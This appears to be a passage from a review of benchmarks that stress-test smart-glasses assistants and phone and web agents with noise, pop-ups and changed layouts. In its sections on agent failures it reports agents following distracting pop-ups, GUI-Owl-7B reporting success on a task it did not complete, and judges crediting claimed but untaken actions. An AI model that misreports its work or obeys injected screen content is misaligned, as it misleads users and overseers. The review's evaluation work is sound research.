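Most of the real-time models got 29% to 59% of the items right (rounded down) on the four tasks other than translation. The average in this table weights every item equally.

| Model | Search-grounded | Closed-book | Tool calling | Side talk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 29.4% | 20.4% | 5.7% | 59.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 35.8% | 29.8% | 7.3% | 60.4% | 33.1% |
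| GPT-4o Audio | 50.5% | 59.4% | 8.9% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 10.1% | 31.5% | 63.0% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with Whisper | 57.8% | 70.6% | 35.7% | 73.8% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.0% | 46.8% | 44.4% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 48.8% | 61.4% | 68.1% | 91.4% | 71.3% |

Some of these failures have little to do with hearing. GPT-4o Audio got only 8.9% in tool calling partly because it sometimes didn't follow the instructions and replied directly to the wearer. Kimi-Audio's 47.0% on side talk is about what it would get by treating everything as a request. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

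The translation scores are harder to compare because three of the models could process only the first 30 seconds of a conversation, while GPT-5 with Whisper received each turn separately, with the speaker already identified.

### Noise and place

Five of the seven models did 3% to 15% worse outdoors than indoors. Kimi-Audio did better outdoors, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the noisy recordings in its training data. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well in noisy outdoor places as in quiet indoor ones. The next table gives accuracy for some of the noise types.

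| Background | Recordings | GPT-4o Audio | GPT-5 with Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet office | 624 | 51.9% | 63.0% | 68.1% | 76.9% |
| Rustling leaves | 470 | 41.7% | 59.4% | 54.3% | 71.9% |
| Conversation at 1 metre | 630 | 42.2% | 55.6% | 63.5% | 71.1% |
| Vehicles at 15 metres | 402 | 40.3% | 61.9% | 62.9% | 73.9% |
| Construction at 15 metres | 358 | 36.9% | 52.0% | 47.2% | 74.0% |
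| Wind | 42 | 35.7% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 40.5% |

Wind greatly reduced the accuracy of both versions of Gemini, including the one that handled other noise well. Lin and colleagues write that wind lowered every system's performance, but GPT-5 with Whisper scored 57.1% in wind, almost the same as its overall average. That score comes from only 42 recordings, so the system's true accuracy in wind could be from 42% to 71%.

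The main weakness of the comparison is that the quiet and noisy recordings aren't matched pairs. They contain different requests from different sessions, and the mix of tasks may differ too. Lin and colleagues count the recordings with rustling leaves as quiet because the noise was negligible, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash did 9 points worse on them than on recordings with vehicles nearby. Leaves can hardly be a greater obstacle than traffic, so something else must differ between the two groups.

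A difference in the mix of tasks between indoor and outdoor recordings could by itself produce the pattern that Lin and colleagues found. If tool calling's share of the recordings were 20 percentage points larger outdoors than indoors, and noise had no effect, the models' scores on each task imply that GPT-4o Audio would score about 10 points lower outdoors and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 5 points lower. The reasoning version of Gemini would lose only 1 point, because its tool-calling score is close to its average on the other tasks. Kimi-Audio would gain 6 points, because tool calling is its best task. Comparing indoor and outdoor recordings within each task would show how much of the pattern remains.

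Noise probably caused some of the errors, though. On the 358 recordings made near construction work, the reasoning version of Gemini beat the ordinary one by 27 points, while its largest lead on any single task was 24 points, in tool calling. Many of these recordings must also come from tasks other than tool calling, since GPT-4o Audio got 36.9% of them right.

### What a matched version would need

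A matched version of WearVox would need to record each request with and without the noise, keeping the speaker, place and glasses the same. A close match is easy when the noise pauses for a while, as construction noise does at lunchtime.

Another method is to record the voice and the disturbance separately through the glasses and mix them afterwards. For *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (2025), researchers put a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses on a dummy head and recorded the wearer's speech and the side talk separately. The same recording of each request is then available with and without side talk, and the mixture preserves the differences between the microphones. As in other mixed clips, though, the wearer doesn't speak up over the disturbance.

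If neither method is practical, testers can rotate the scripts so that every request comes up equally often in each place. This removes differences in tasks and questions, though not in speakers.

Pairing also reduces the number of recordings needed. Suppose noise changes 15% of all answers from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a tester would need about 800 requests recorded twice, or 1,600 recordings. With unmatched recordings, the tester would need about 3,100.

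### Reasoning takes time

Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 1.6 seconds across all five tasks to produce the first word of its response without reasoning, and 5.5 seconds with reasoning. Most of the added delay came from two tasks.

| Task | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Delay without reasoning | Delay with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 44.4% | 68.1% | 1.4 s | 2.1 s |
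| Closed-book questions | 46.8% | 61.4% | 1.4 s | 2.3 s |
| Side talk rejection | 88.2% | 91.4% | 1.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Search-grounded questions | 49.0% | 48.8% | 1.5 s | 9.2 s |
| Translation | 50.3% | 70.1% | 2.1 s | 11.3 s |

Reasoning raised tool-calling accuracy by 24 points and added 0.7 seconds of delay. On search-grounded questions, it added almost 8 seconds without improving accuracy, so a developer could turn reasoning on for commands and off for searches. The delay hardly matters for side talk when the model should stay silent.

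Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes speech models inherently more robust to noise, the opposite of its effect with the irrelevant labels in Distract-Bench. A model that reasons may be able to work out a misheard word from the rest of the request. But the evidence comes from one model and unmatched recordings.

Researchers are trying to shorten or hide the wait. Some models reason while the user is still speaking. According to *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), a short but difficult question leaves too little time for this, and the model must start before hearing the whole request. *AURAL* (2026) reports cutting the time to the first word of the answer about twelvefold with latent reasoning, in which the model works through a problem without writing out the steps.

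In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the model make short spoken remarks about the task while it reasons, so that the user doesn't wait in silence. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of one that reasons silently. However, it makes its first remark as soon as the user finishes speaking. On smart glasses, it would first have to decide whether the user was talking to it, or it would answer side talk aloud.

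### What several microphones add

The voice of a bystander on the left reaches the microphones on that side slightly earlier and louder than those on the right, while the wearer's mouth stays at nearly the same short distance from each microphone. These differences help show who is speaking, but a model can't use them if it receives only one channel of audio.

Each model in the main comparison received one channel, which Lin and colleagues made by *beamforming*, or combining the signals from several microphones to strengthen sound from one direction and weaken the rest. To find out what beamforming loses, they trained two versions of a model based on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. One received only the beamformed channel, and the other also received the original signal from one microphone, usually the one with the best signal-to-noise ratio.

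The second channel raised accuracy at rejecting side talk from 85.4% to 93.9%, which cut errors from about one in seven to one in sixteen. Tool calling improved from 58.5% to 63.9%, while scores on the two kinds of question barely changed. This comparison is matched, unlike the one between quiet and noisy places, because both versions received the same recordings. A developer who tested such glasses with single-channel audio would have concluded that they respond to side talk more than twice as often as they do.

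Models can identify some side talk from the words alone. Jin and colleagues gave newer models only the transcripts, and the models were right 71% to 72% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that always stayed silent. Requests to play music or check a calendar are easy to recognise, so a stricter test would have the wearer ask the same question, such as "What time is it?", once to the glasses and once to a friend. Extra microphones may help little here because the voice comes from the same mouth both times, so the model would have to rely on tone or on what came before.

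The benefit also depends on the device. In a separate transcription test with simulated audio, the second channel lowered the word error rate from 8.6% to 7.4%. When Lin and colleagues tested a different pair of channels from the pair used in training, the rate was about 8.2%, so roughly two-thirds of the benefit disappeared. *SEA-LM* (2026), from researchers at Google and the University of Maryland, addresses this problem by training one model on 1,211 simulated microphone arrangements.

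More channels don't always help. In the challenge run by Gao and colleagues, one team tried two ways of using four microphones to separate the speakers, then chose to average the channels instead. The team came second in transcribing conversations between two people. But that task required a transcript of everybody's speech, so there was no side talk to ignore.

Many general-purpose audio models still use one channel, according to *Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* (2026). *MiDashengLM-Spatial* (2026) has a matched test for this that swaps the left and right channels and repeats a question about where a sound comes from. A model that averages the channels gives the same answer both times, so at least one answer is wrong.

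### WearVQA: questions about what the wearer sees

*WearVQA* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a visual counterpart to WearVox, with 2,500 questions about first-person photographs. The questions are ones a wearer might ask, such as what a price would be after a 20% discount. Paid participants wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses took pictures and videos of everyday life, with instructions to include some of poor quality. In 54% of the pictures, the subject is blurred, dark, partly hidden, cut off, rotated or too small.

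Ten models scored between 24% and 52%, and GPT-4o scored highest. The models would have scored higher on the original questions, because Chang and colleagues removed every question that all the main models answered correctly. They also marked an answer wrong if it began with words like "The image shows", since a wearer isn't looking at an image. A newer open model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 51.9% in Jin and colleagues' tests.

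Every model did worse on the poor pictures, by 6 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 58.5% on good pictures, 41.8% when something hid part of the subject and 30.9% when the subject was too small. In low light, however, it scored 58.5%, the same as on good pictures. Chang and colleagues suggest that the main subject is often lit while darkness hides the distracting objects around it, but they didn't test this by comparing a picture with a darkened copy.

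The good and poor pictures show different things, so most of these comparisons have the same weakness as those in WearVox. Removing easy questions probably took out more questions about good pictures than about poor ones, which would make the loss from poor quality look smaller than it was.

In their one matched comparison, Chang and colleagues showed models the same 413 pictures at two resolutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 7.5 points at the higher resolution, while GPT-4o lost 2.1. Higher resolution therefore doesn't always help, even though small subjects were the hardest to recognise.

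Both benchmarks come from Meta, which sells smart glasses and so has an interest in results that favour the glasses' microphones. Outside researchers have also found that pictures from such glasses are difficult for models. For *SUPERGLASSES*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University collected 2,422 pictures with glasses from three manufacturers. Many of the questions about these pictures require facts from the web, and the best model without a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 43.0% right.

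## AndroidReality: phone agents that meet pop-ups, delays and changed layouts

The WearVox models had to choose one function and fill in its details, whereas a *screen-operating agent* works through a whole task on a phone or computer by tapping, swiping and typing. At each step, it receives the user's request, a screenshot and a record of its earlier actions, and it returns one action, such as a tap at a particular point. Software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the agent reports that it has finished. A pop-up or delay can interfere at any step, but the agent can also correct earlier mistakes as it goes.

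### Distraction on a single screenshot

In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an early test from 1,198 simulated screenshots, each with a goal and some irrelevant content that GPT-4 wrote. In 662 of them, a pop-up box appears over an online shop. The others have a false result among real search results (250), an invented product among recommendations (176) or chat messages that explain how to do something else (110).

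Ten models each chose one action per screenshot. Ma and colleagues scored an action as faithful if it served the goal, for example by pressing "No thanks", as distracted if it followed the irrelevant content, and as invalid if it matched nothing available on the screen.

On the pop-ups, 86.6% of GPT-4o's actions were faithful and 6.5% were distracted. When the researchers made the screen easier to read by also listing the available buttons as text, invalid actions almost disappeared, but distracted actions rose to 26.0% and faithful ones fell to 73.0%.

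SeeClick, a model trained to operate screens, followed only 2.2% of the pop-ups, the lowest rate of the ten models. But 91.2% of its actions were invalid, so it mostly failed to act. When the buttons were listed, it followed 12.4%.

These scores measure how often a model follows a distraction, but there was no distraction-free condition to measure how many actions it would otherwise have got right. A test based on a single screenshot also can't measure whether an agent recovers from a mistake. One agent may open an irrelevant offer, press "Back" at the next step and lose a few seconds, while another may close the offer correctly and then lose track of its task. The test scores the first as distracted and the second as faithful, although only the first would finish the task.

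*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used whole tasks recorded from volunteers' everyday use of websites and desktop programs. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open agent, completed 21.6% of the normal tasks and 4.7% of those with a problem such as a login page, an advertisement or a lost connection. The two groups contain different tasks, so the problems may not explain the whole gap. The screenshots were still fixed in advance. A task counted as completed only if every action matched the volunteer's, so an agent that made a mistake and corrected it would fail.

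### A permission dialog in a running app

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to running apps. Its 152 tasks use eight popular apps for shopping, maps, travel, video and social media. At each step, a program reads the phone's own description of the screen and shows an interruption if certain words appear. A second program checks whether the phone has reached the state the task requires, so the agent may take detours.

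Suppose the agent has to find a route in Amap, a Chinese map app. After the agent opens the app, the program finds at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" on the screen, and a dialog then asks for permission to use the phone's location. If the agent denies permission, the app closes because it can't work without the location. If the agent accepts, the phone switches to the settings, where the agent has to turn the permission on before it can return to the map. A test with one screenshot would end when the agent chose a button, before either of these outcomes.

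The two strongest models coped well with these dialogs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o completed all the tasks with a permission dialog that they had completed without one, though there were only about 14 such tasks in the whole benchmark. Across all types of interruption, every agent did worse:

| Agent | Clean | With interruptions | Flip rate | Tasks lost | Tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
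| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 26% | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 33% | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 47% | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 52% | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 60% | 55 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues report a "robust success rate", which is 1 minus the flip rate, and the last two columns follow from their percentages. The flip rates probably include some losses caused by chance. A low-battery warning is unlikely to help an agent buy something, so most of the tasks gained probably come from chance differences between runs. Chance should also cause about as many losses, which could account for more than half of the 40 tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-72B lost.

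Much of the remaining loss comes from interruptions that the agent can't close. When a dialog offered both "Install Now" and "Close", agents usually chose "Close", and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still completed 96% of the tasks it had completed without interruptions. When "Install Now" was the only button, it completed 41% of them. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the share fell from 82% to 9%.

An agent can respond correctly to an interruption and still fail the task. In one failed run, GPT-4o detected that an app had crashed, reopened it and returned to the search page. The crash had erased the search term, but GPT-4o pressed the search button without retyping it, apparently because its record of earlier actions showed that it had already entered the term.

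### Three places to interfere

In August 2026, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, tested a wider range of disturbances. They started from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks that agents carry out on an emulator, a software copy of a phone. They kept its tasks and its automatic checks, and put a layer of software between the agent and the phone. A clean step works like this:

next state = *T*(current state, action)

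Here *T* stands for how the phone responds. With the extra layer, a step becomes:

next state = *T′*(current state, *A*(action))
screen shown to the agent = *S*(next state)

*A* can delay or drop the action, *T′* can insert an unexpected screen, and *S* can change how the screen looks. The 24 disturbances fall into three groups, one for each of *A*, *T′* and *S*. The task counts in the last column are calculated from the published success rates.

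| What changes | Examples | Disturbances | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees (*S*) | Larger text, dark mode, smaller display scale, sideways screen | 8 | 44 |
| What happens next (*T′*) | Permission dialogs, advertisements, notifications, update prompts | 10 | 44 |
| Whether the action takes effect (*A*) | Delayed or dropped taps, frozen screens, app crashes | 6 | 28 |

In AndroidReality, only the interruptions in the second row test distraction, because only they add irrelevant content. Larger text tests whether an agent can adapt to a changed screen, and dropped taps test whether it can notice that nothing has happened.

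Each task has one disturbance, which is the same for every agent. Liu and colleagues ran eight open agents once on each task in each condition and report drops of 13 to 36 points. The two extremes of that range need separate treatment. The 36-point drop belongs to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose clean score comes from its makers' paper rather than from the same set-up, so it isn't a matched comparison. The same problem affects an older version of UI-TARS, whose results imply a drop of about 7 points, below the reported range. The other six agents have matched scores:

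| Agent | Clean | Disturbed | Drop (points) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 | 0.76 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 | 0.65 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 | 0.54 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 | 0.69 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 | 0.65 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 | 0.64 |

The number before "B" is each model's size in billions of parameters. In both GUI-Owl and GUI-Owl-1.5, the 32B model had the highest clean score but not the highest relative robustness. All six models come from one family of agents, so they may share weaknesses that other agents don't have.

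### Changed layouts, failed taps and interruptions

Liu and colleagues report that changes to what the agent sees harmed the agents most uniformly. These agents choose a point on the screen to tap and have learned roughly where buttons tend to be. When the display scale changes or the screen turns sideways, the button moves, but the agent may still tap the old place. When nothing happens, it taps there again, in extreme cases dozens of times. None of the agents avoided this harm, probably because they all depend on choosing the right point and the new layout stays for the whole task.

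A small layout shift can also cause an error that the agent doesn't notice. One task was to save a contact called Hugo Pereira with his phone number. Smaller text moved the fields on the form, and GUI-Owl-7B typed the number into the "Company" field and saved the contact.

Failed actions did the least harm to most agents, because agents tend to repeat their last action when the screen hasn't changed. This habit wastes dozens of taps when a button has moved, but it is the right response when a tap has been dropped. AndroidReality's default setting drops each action with a probability of 8%, so the chance of losing at least one action in a ten-step task is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. An agent that never noticed a lost tap could therefore fail more than half of such tasks, while one that retried would usually need only an extra step or two. The test allows 20 times as many steps as a person needs,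 which leaves plenty of room for retries.

GUI-Owl-1.5-8B was an exception to this order. It lost 19.6 points from failed actions and 13.6 from changes to the screen.

Interruptions had the most variable effect, from a drop of 2.3 points for GUI-Owl-1.5-4B to 29.5 for GUI-Owl-1.5-2B. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some agents closing a pop-up and moving on while others treat it as part of the task. In one example, GUI-Owl-7B had to delete three recipes from a cooking app, and a pop-up appeared with the message "Verify this action". The agent pressed "Continue", ticked every box on three pages of a fake security review and ran out of steps before it reached the recipes.

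An agent can also fail after closing the interruption. When the task was to set the screen to full brightness, GUI-Owl-7B opened the right panel, dismissed a notification about a new message and ended up back on the home screen. It then reported success without changing the brightness. *Caution for the Environment* would have scored that dismissal as faithful.

Results for single disturbances are less reliable than those for the three groups. Message notifications appear to have lowered success the most, from an average of 73% to 13% across the six GUI-Owl agents. But each agent's rate is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that only five tasks had this disturbance. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored higher with dark mode, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice of tasks affected that result.

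### Why a small drop can mean little

GUI-Owl-1.5-4B had the smallest drop of the six, both overall and from interruptions, but it was also the weakest agent. It completed only 43.1% of the clean tasks, so it had fewer successes to lose. It lost 31% of its clean successes, while GUI-Owl-7B lost only 24% despite a larger drop in percentage points.

The result for interruptions is even less reassuring, because gains on some tasks probably hid losses on others, as they did in MoGround. The agent completed 14 of those 44 tasks in the clean condition and 13 with interruptions. But message notifications alone reduced its success from 40% to zero, which is two tasks if there were five. For the total to fall by only one, the agent must then have gained at least one task under another type of interruption. Its low starting point doesn't fully explain the small drop, since it still had 14 tasks to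 lose.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make GUI-Owl-7B more robust by having it check, before each action, whether it is stuck, whether its last action worked, whether something is in the way and whether it is still on the right task. If it finds a problem, it tries to fix it before continuing. With these checks, the number of failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The agent got better at its tasks in general but not much less sensitive to disturbances, since the gap between the two conditions only narrowed from 16 tasks to 15.

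### Pop-ups as text

Some agents receive the screen as an accessibility tree, a structured text list of its buttons, fields and labels. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) added pop-ups to the accessibility trees of websites and desktop programs and asked language models for the next action. Most of the models responded wrongly to the pop-up in 2% of cases or fewer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15%.

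Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving an agent the screen in a different form could prevent some distraction. A pop-up in a text description doesn't hide anything, and its label identifies it. But GPT-4o, which was almost never distracted by the text pop-ups, became easier to distract when Ma and colleagues added a list of buttons to its screenshot. The list named the buttons but didn't show which ones belonged to the pop-up's offer, which may be why it didn't help.

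The agents in D-GARA usually had a screenshot and the exact positions of items on the screen, and they still failed many tasks. Without the positions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score without interruptions fell from 80.3% to 45.3%, mainly because it could identify what to press but not locate it. Interruptions then lowered its score by only 4 points instead of 12, another small drop from a low starting score. MIRAGE-Bench stops after one action, so it can't show whether an agent that ignores a text pop-up goes on to finish the task.

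### AnTrap compares agents with people

The disturbances might simply make the tasks too hard for anyone. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, checked this by testing people as well as 16 models. Their benchmark, AnTrap, extends AndroidWorld to 236 tasks and adds one disturbance to each attempt. This table shows three of its ten types:

| | Clean | Pop-up or alert | Frozen screen | Sudden exit from the app |
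|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 26.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 28.0% | 23.7% | 13.6% |

People lost almost no points, so the tasks were still possible. The three commercial models lost about 10 points from pop-ups, half as many as GUI-Owl-7B. They are newer and stronger than the open agents in AndroidReality, but none is current.

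UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed only 29.7% of the clean tasks here, whereas Liu and colleagues used its developers' figure of 64.2%. If its true clean score in Liu and colleagues' set-up was near 30%, most of the 36-point drop would disappear. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but AnTrap includes all the AndroidWorld tasks.

Frozen screens did as much harm as pop-ups in AnTrap, whereas failed actions were the least harmful type of disruption for most agents in AndroidReality. The difference may be due to the time allowed. An AnTrap screen can stay frozen for up to a quarter of the normal number of steps, but the agent gets only 15% more steps to make up for it. AndroidReality's result is more relevant to developers whose users will wait, and AnTrap's to those whose users expect a quick answer.

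Reasoning made little difference to robustness. Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning version lost an average of 6.1 points across the disturbances, and its ordinary version lost 5.8. The losses in three other pairs of models were also within about a point of each other. Reasoning models lost more than their base models in Distract-Bench, but its labels suggested a wrong answer to a particular problem, whereas a delivery notification gives an agent nothing to reason from.

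Gan and colleagues also trained GUI-Owl-7B on 600 other tasks, rewarding it for completing them. Training without disturbances raised its score on undisturbed tasks by 6.8 points but its score with pop-ups by only 2.1, so the gap between the two grew. Training with pop-ups raised the score with pop-ups by 11 points, from 43.2% to 54.2%. The same method hardly helped with sudden exits from the app, raising the score from 26.3% to 29.2%. Closing a pop-up takes one correct action, but after an exit the agent must work out from its history what is left to do. Training with all ten disturbances together gave much smaller gains, perhaps because each one came up too rarely.

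Some of AnTrap's other disturbances imitate the agent's own mistakes. For example, the software may move a tap by 20 to 50 pixels or show the agent an old screenshot. These disturbances are useful for testing recovery, but because AnTrap's overall average includes them, it doesn't measure how well an agent copes with problems in the phone itself.

### How close this comes to a real phone

AndroidReality and AnTrap both run on emulators with AndroidWorld's fairly simple apps. *MobileExplorer* (2026) reports that an average AndroidWorld screen has about 20 items an agent can tap or fill in, and that real apps are often much denser. AndroidWorld also has no other apps competing for the phone's memory and processor. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) comes closer to real phone use by running tasks on a real device and adding simulated delays and pop-ups. Its pop-ups block every other action until the agent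 closes them, so they are stricter than many real ones.

AndroidReality also adds only one disturbance per task, while a real phone may show a notification during a slow download in dark mode. The effects of separate disturbances don't reliably add up, as τ-Voice found with noise, accents and interruptions, so AndroidReality's scores can't be combined to predict how an agent would handle several disturbances at once.

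The largest gap is that none of these studies measured how often each disturbance happens on real phones, so, as with Distract-Bench, the drops can't show how much worse an agent would perform in ordinary use. In Chen and colleagues' study, network problems made up 43% of the interruptions and permission dialogs 9%. They write that this mix reflects everyday experience but cite no measurements. About 4% of the tasks in GUI-Robust contain a problem, but Yang and colleagues included those tasks deliberately, and the tasks come from computers rather than phones.

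Gan and colleagues had the data for a better estimate. Before building AnTrap, they ran agents on 600 everyday tasks in more than 30 popular apps, using physical phones with ordinary network connections. Two of the researchers reviewed the recordings step by step to decide which types of problem to include. They report the types but not how often each occurred.

An average frequency would still be misleading for some of the disturbances. Pop-ups and dropped taps come and go, but text size and dark mode are settings that people choose and keep. If one person in ten uses large text, the agent faces it on every task for those people, rather than on a random tenth of everyone's tasks. Many of them have poor eyesight and may benefit most from an agent that can operate the phone for them. For these settings, a developer needs a separate score for each group of users.

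## The same tasks on live websites and in consumer chatbots

AndroidReality ran on an emulator, where the testers decided what would go wrong. A live website has its own cookie banners, advertisements and redesigned menus, and researchers have no version without them for comparison. They can still compare results across settings. Some have given agents the same tasks on saved and live pages, and others have asked a model the same questions through an API and through a consumer chatbot.

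### Online-Mind2Web and the 90% scores

In early 2025, several developers of *web agents*, which carry out tasks in a browser, reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, thought these scores were too optimistic and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each attempt from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

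Four of the six agents they tested, including SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, completed about 30% of the tasks. The table compares three of the agents' results with the WebVoyager scores that Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) collected from developers' reports for *Emergence WebVoyager*.

| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported | Online-Mind2Web, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |
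| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 87% | 61.3% |

Much of the gap comes from the tasks rather than from moving out of the laboratory, since both benchmarks use live websites. A language model wrote many of WebVoyager's tasks, and they often need little more than a web search. Xue and colleagues built an agent that could only type a query into Google, open a result and look for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the main test, Xue and colleagues also started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google.

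The scoring also differed. WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's final answer, which may describe things the agent never did. When GPT-4o was the judge, its verdicts matched human verdicts on only 74% of attempts. Browser Use's developers checked by hand only the attempts that their own automatic judge had marked as failed or unclear, so their corrections could only raise the score. They also left out 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult.

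Akkil and colleagues then tested Operator on a revised WebVoyager that kept the same 15 websites but had stricter rules and replaced the easiest tasks with harder ones. Operator scored 68.6%. These changes account for 18 of the 26 points between its two scores in the table.

Distraction seems to have played a small part. Of Operator's errors on Online-Mind2Web, 57.7% involved filters or sorting, such as setting the wrong price range, and 19.6% involved navigation. Xue and colleagues mention unexpected pop-ups as one reason failed attempts took more steps. But unlike tests that inject pop-ups, their test had no version without pop-ups for comparison.

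### Current scores depend on the whole system

The 30% figure is out of date for the best agents. *HyWe* (2026), published in October, lists these scores:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| o3 | 79.3% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.8% | 68.9% |

GPT-5 ranks first of the four on WebVoyager and third on Online-Mind2Web. Small open models still score much lower. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports 38.0% on Online-Mind2Web for its better model, which has 9 billion parameters.

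Companies report much higher figures. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, lists 97.0% for Browser Use and 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Steel.dev warns that the two scores come from different judges and aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4, so its 74.7% in *HyWe* is more likely to reflect a different set-up or judge than a weaker model.

The software around a model affects scores as much as the model does. On Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for agents, GPT-5 scores only 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web when it runs inside SeeAct. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 77.5% of a set of long browsing tasks with the paper's own interface, but 33.5% when it used the graphical interface. A score on live websites therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, software and judge.

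### When the offline test accepts only one path

A controlled test can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Mind2Web*, the older collection from which Online-Mind2Web took many of its tasks, contains saved web pages for each task and the actions one person took on them. At each step of an offline test, the agent sees the page that person had reached, regardless of its own earlier choices. Its action is scored as correct only if it matches the recorded one, even if another action would also work.

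*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), which introduced SeeAct, tested agents on 90 tasks both offline and on live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had succeeded.

| Agent | Offline, no errors allowed | Offline, one error allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on recorded tasks | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |

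SeeAct's success rate was three times as high on the live sites as offline, even using the more lenient offline score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a rise from 12% to 36%, probably the same comparison with a slightly different live figure.

This is probably because most tasks can be completed in several ways. A shopper can find a pair of boots through the menu, the search box or a filter, but the offline test accepts only the recorded route. Mismatches also accumulate, so an agent that chose the recorded action 90% of the time would match every step of a seven-step task only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). GUI-Robust scored its desktop and web tasks this way, so its agents may also have been better than their scores suggest.

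Offline tests can also overestimate an agent, as they did with FLAN-T5-XL. With one mistake allowed, it scored twice as high as SeeAct offline, but on the live sites it completed 8 tasks and SeeAct completed 34. Its training had probably taught it to imitate recorded sequences of actions, which is of little use once it has departed from them. Sager and colleagues treat offline success as a lower bound on what an agent can do. Here that holds for the score that allows no mistakes but not for the one that allows a single mistake, because one wrong click on a live site can ruin the task.

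The two tests weren't perfectly matched. The researchers updated the dates in some tasks, replaced tasks that no longer worked, and had a person watch the agent to stop harmful actions, such as placing an order. These changes are unlikely to explain why SeeAct completed 23 more tasks while FLAN-T5-XL completed 14 fewer.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes a compromise for testing phone agents against recorded actions. As long as the agent's actions match the recording, its history contains its own actions and reasoning. After a mismatch, the test inserts the recorded step instead. This makes the history closer to what the agent would have in use, but a correct action that differs from the recording still counts as an error.

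### EgoUseBench: 53 changed outcomes and almost the same total

In November 2026, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoUseBench*, tested computer tasks that begin with what a person wearing smart glasses sees. For example, someone making a snack asks the agent to add the tortillas they are using to an online shopping cart. Six models attempted 200 tasks in three conditions:

- **Text:** the instructions state exactly what the person wants in the end.
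- **Recorded video:** the agent receives the whole first-person video and the person's original requests before it starts.
- **Streamed video:** the video arrives 8 seconds at a time while the agent works, along with any new requests.

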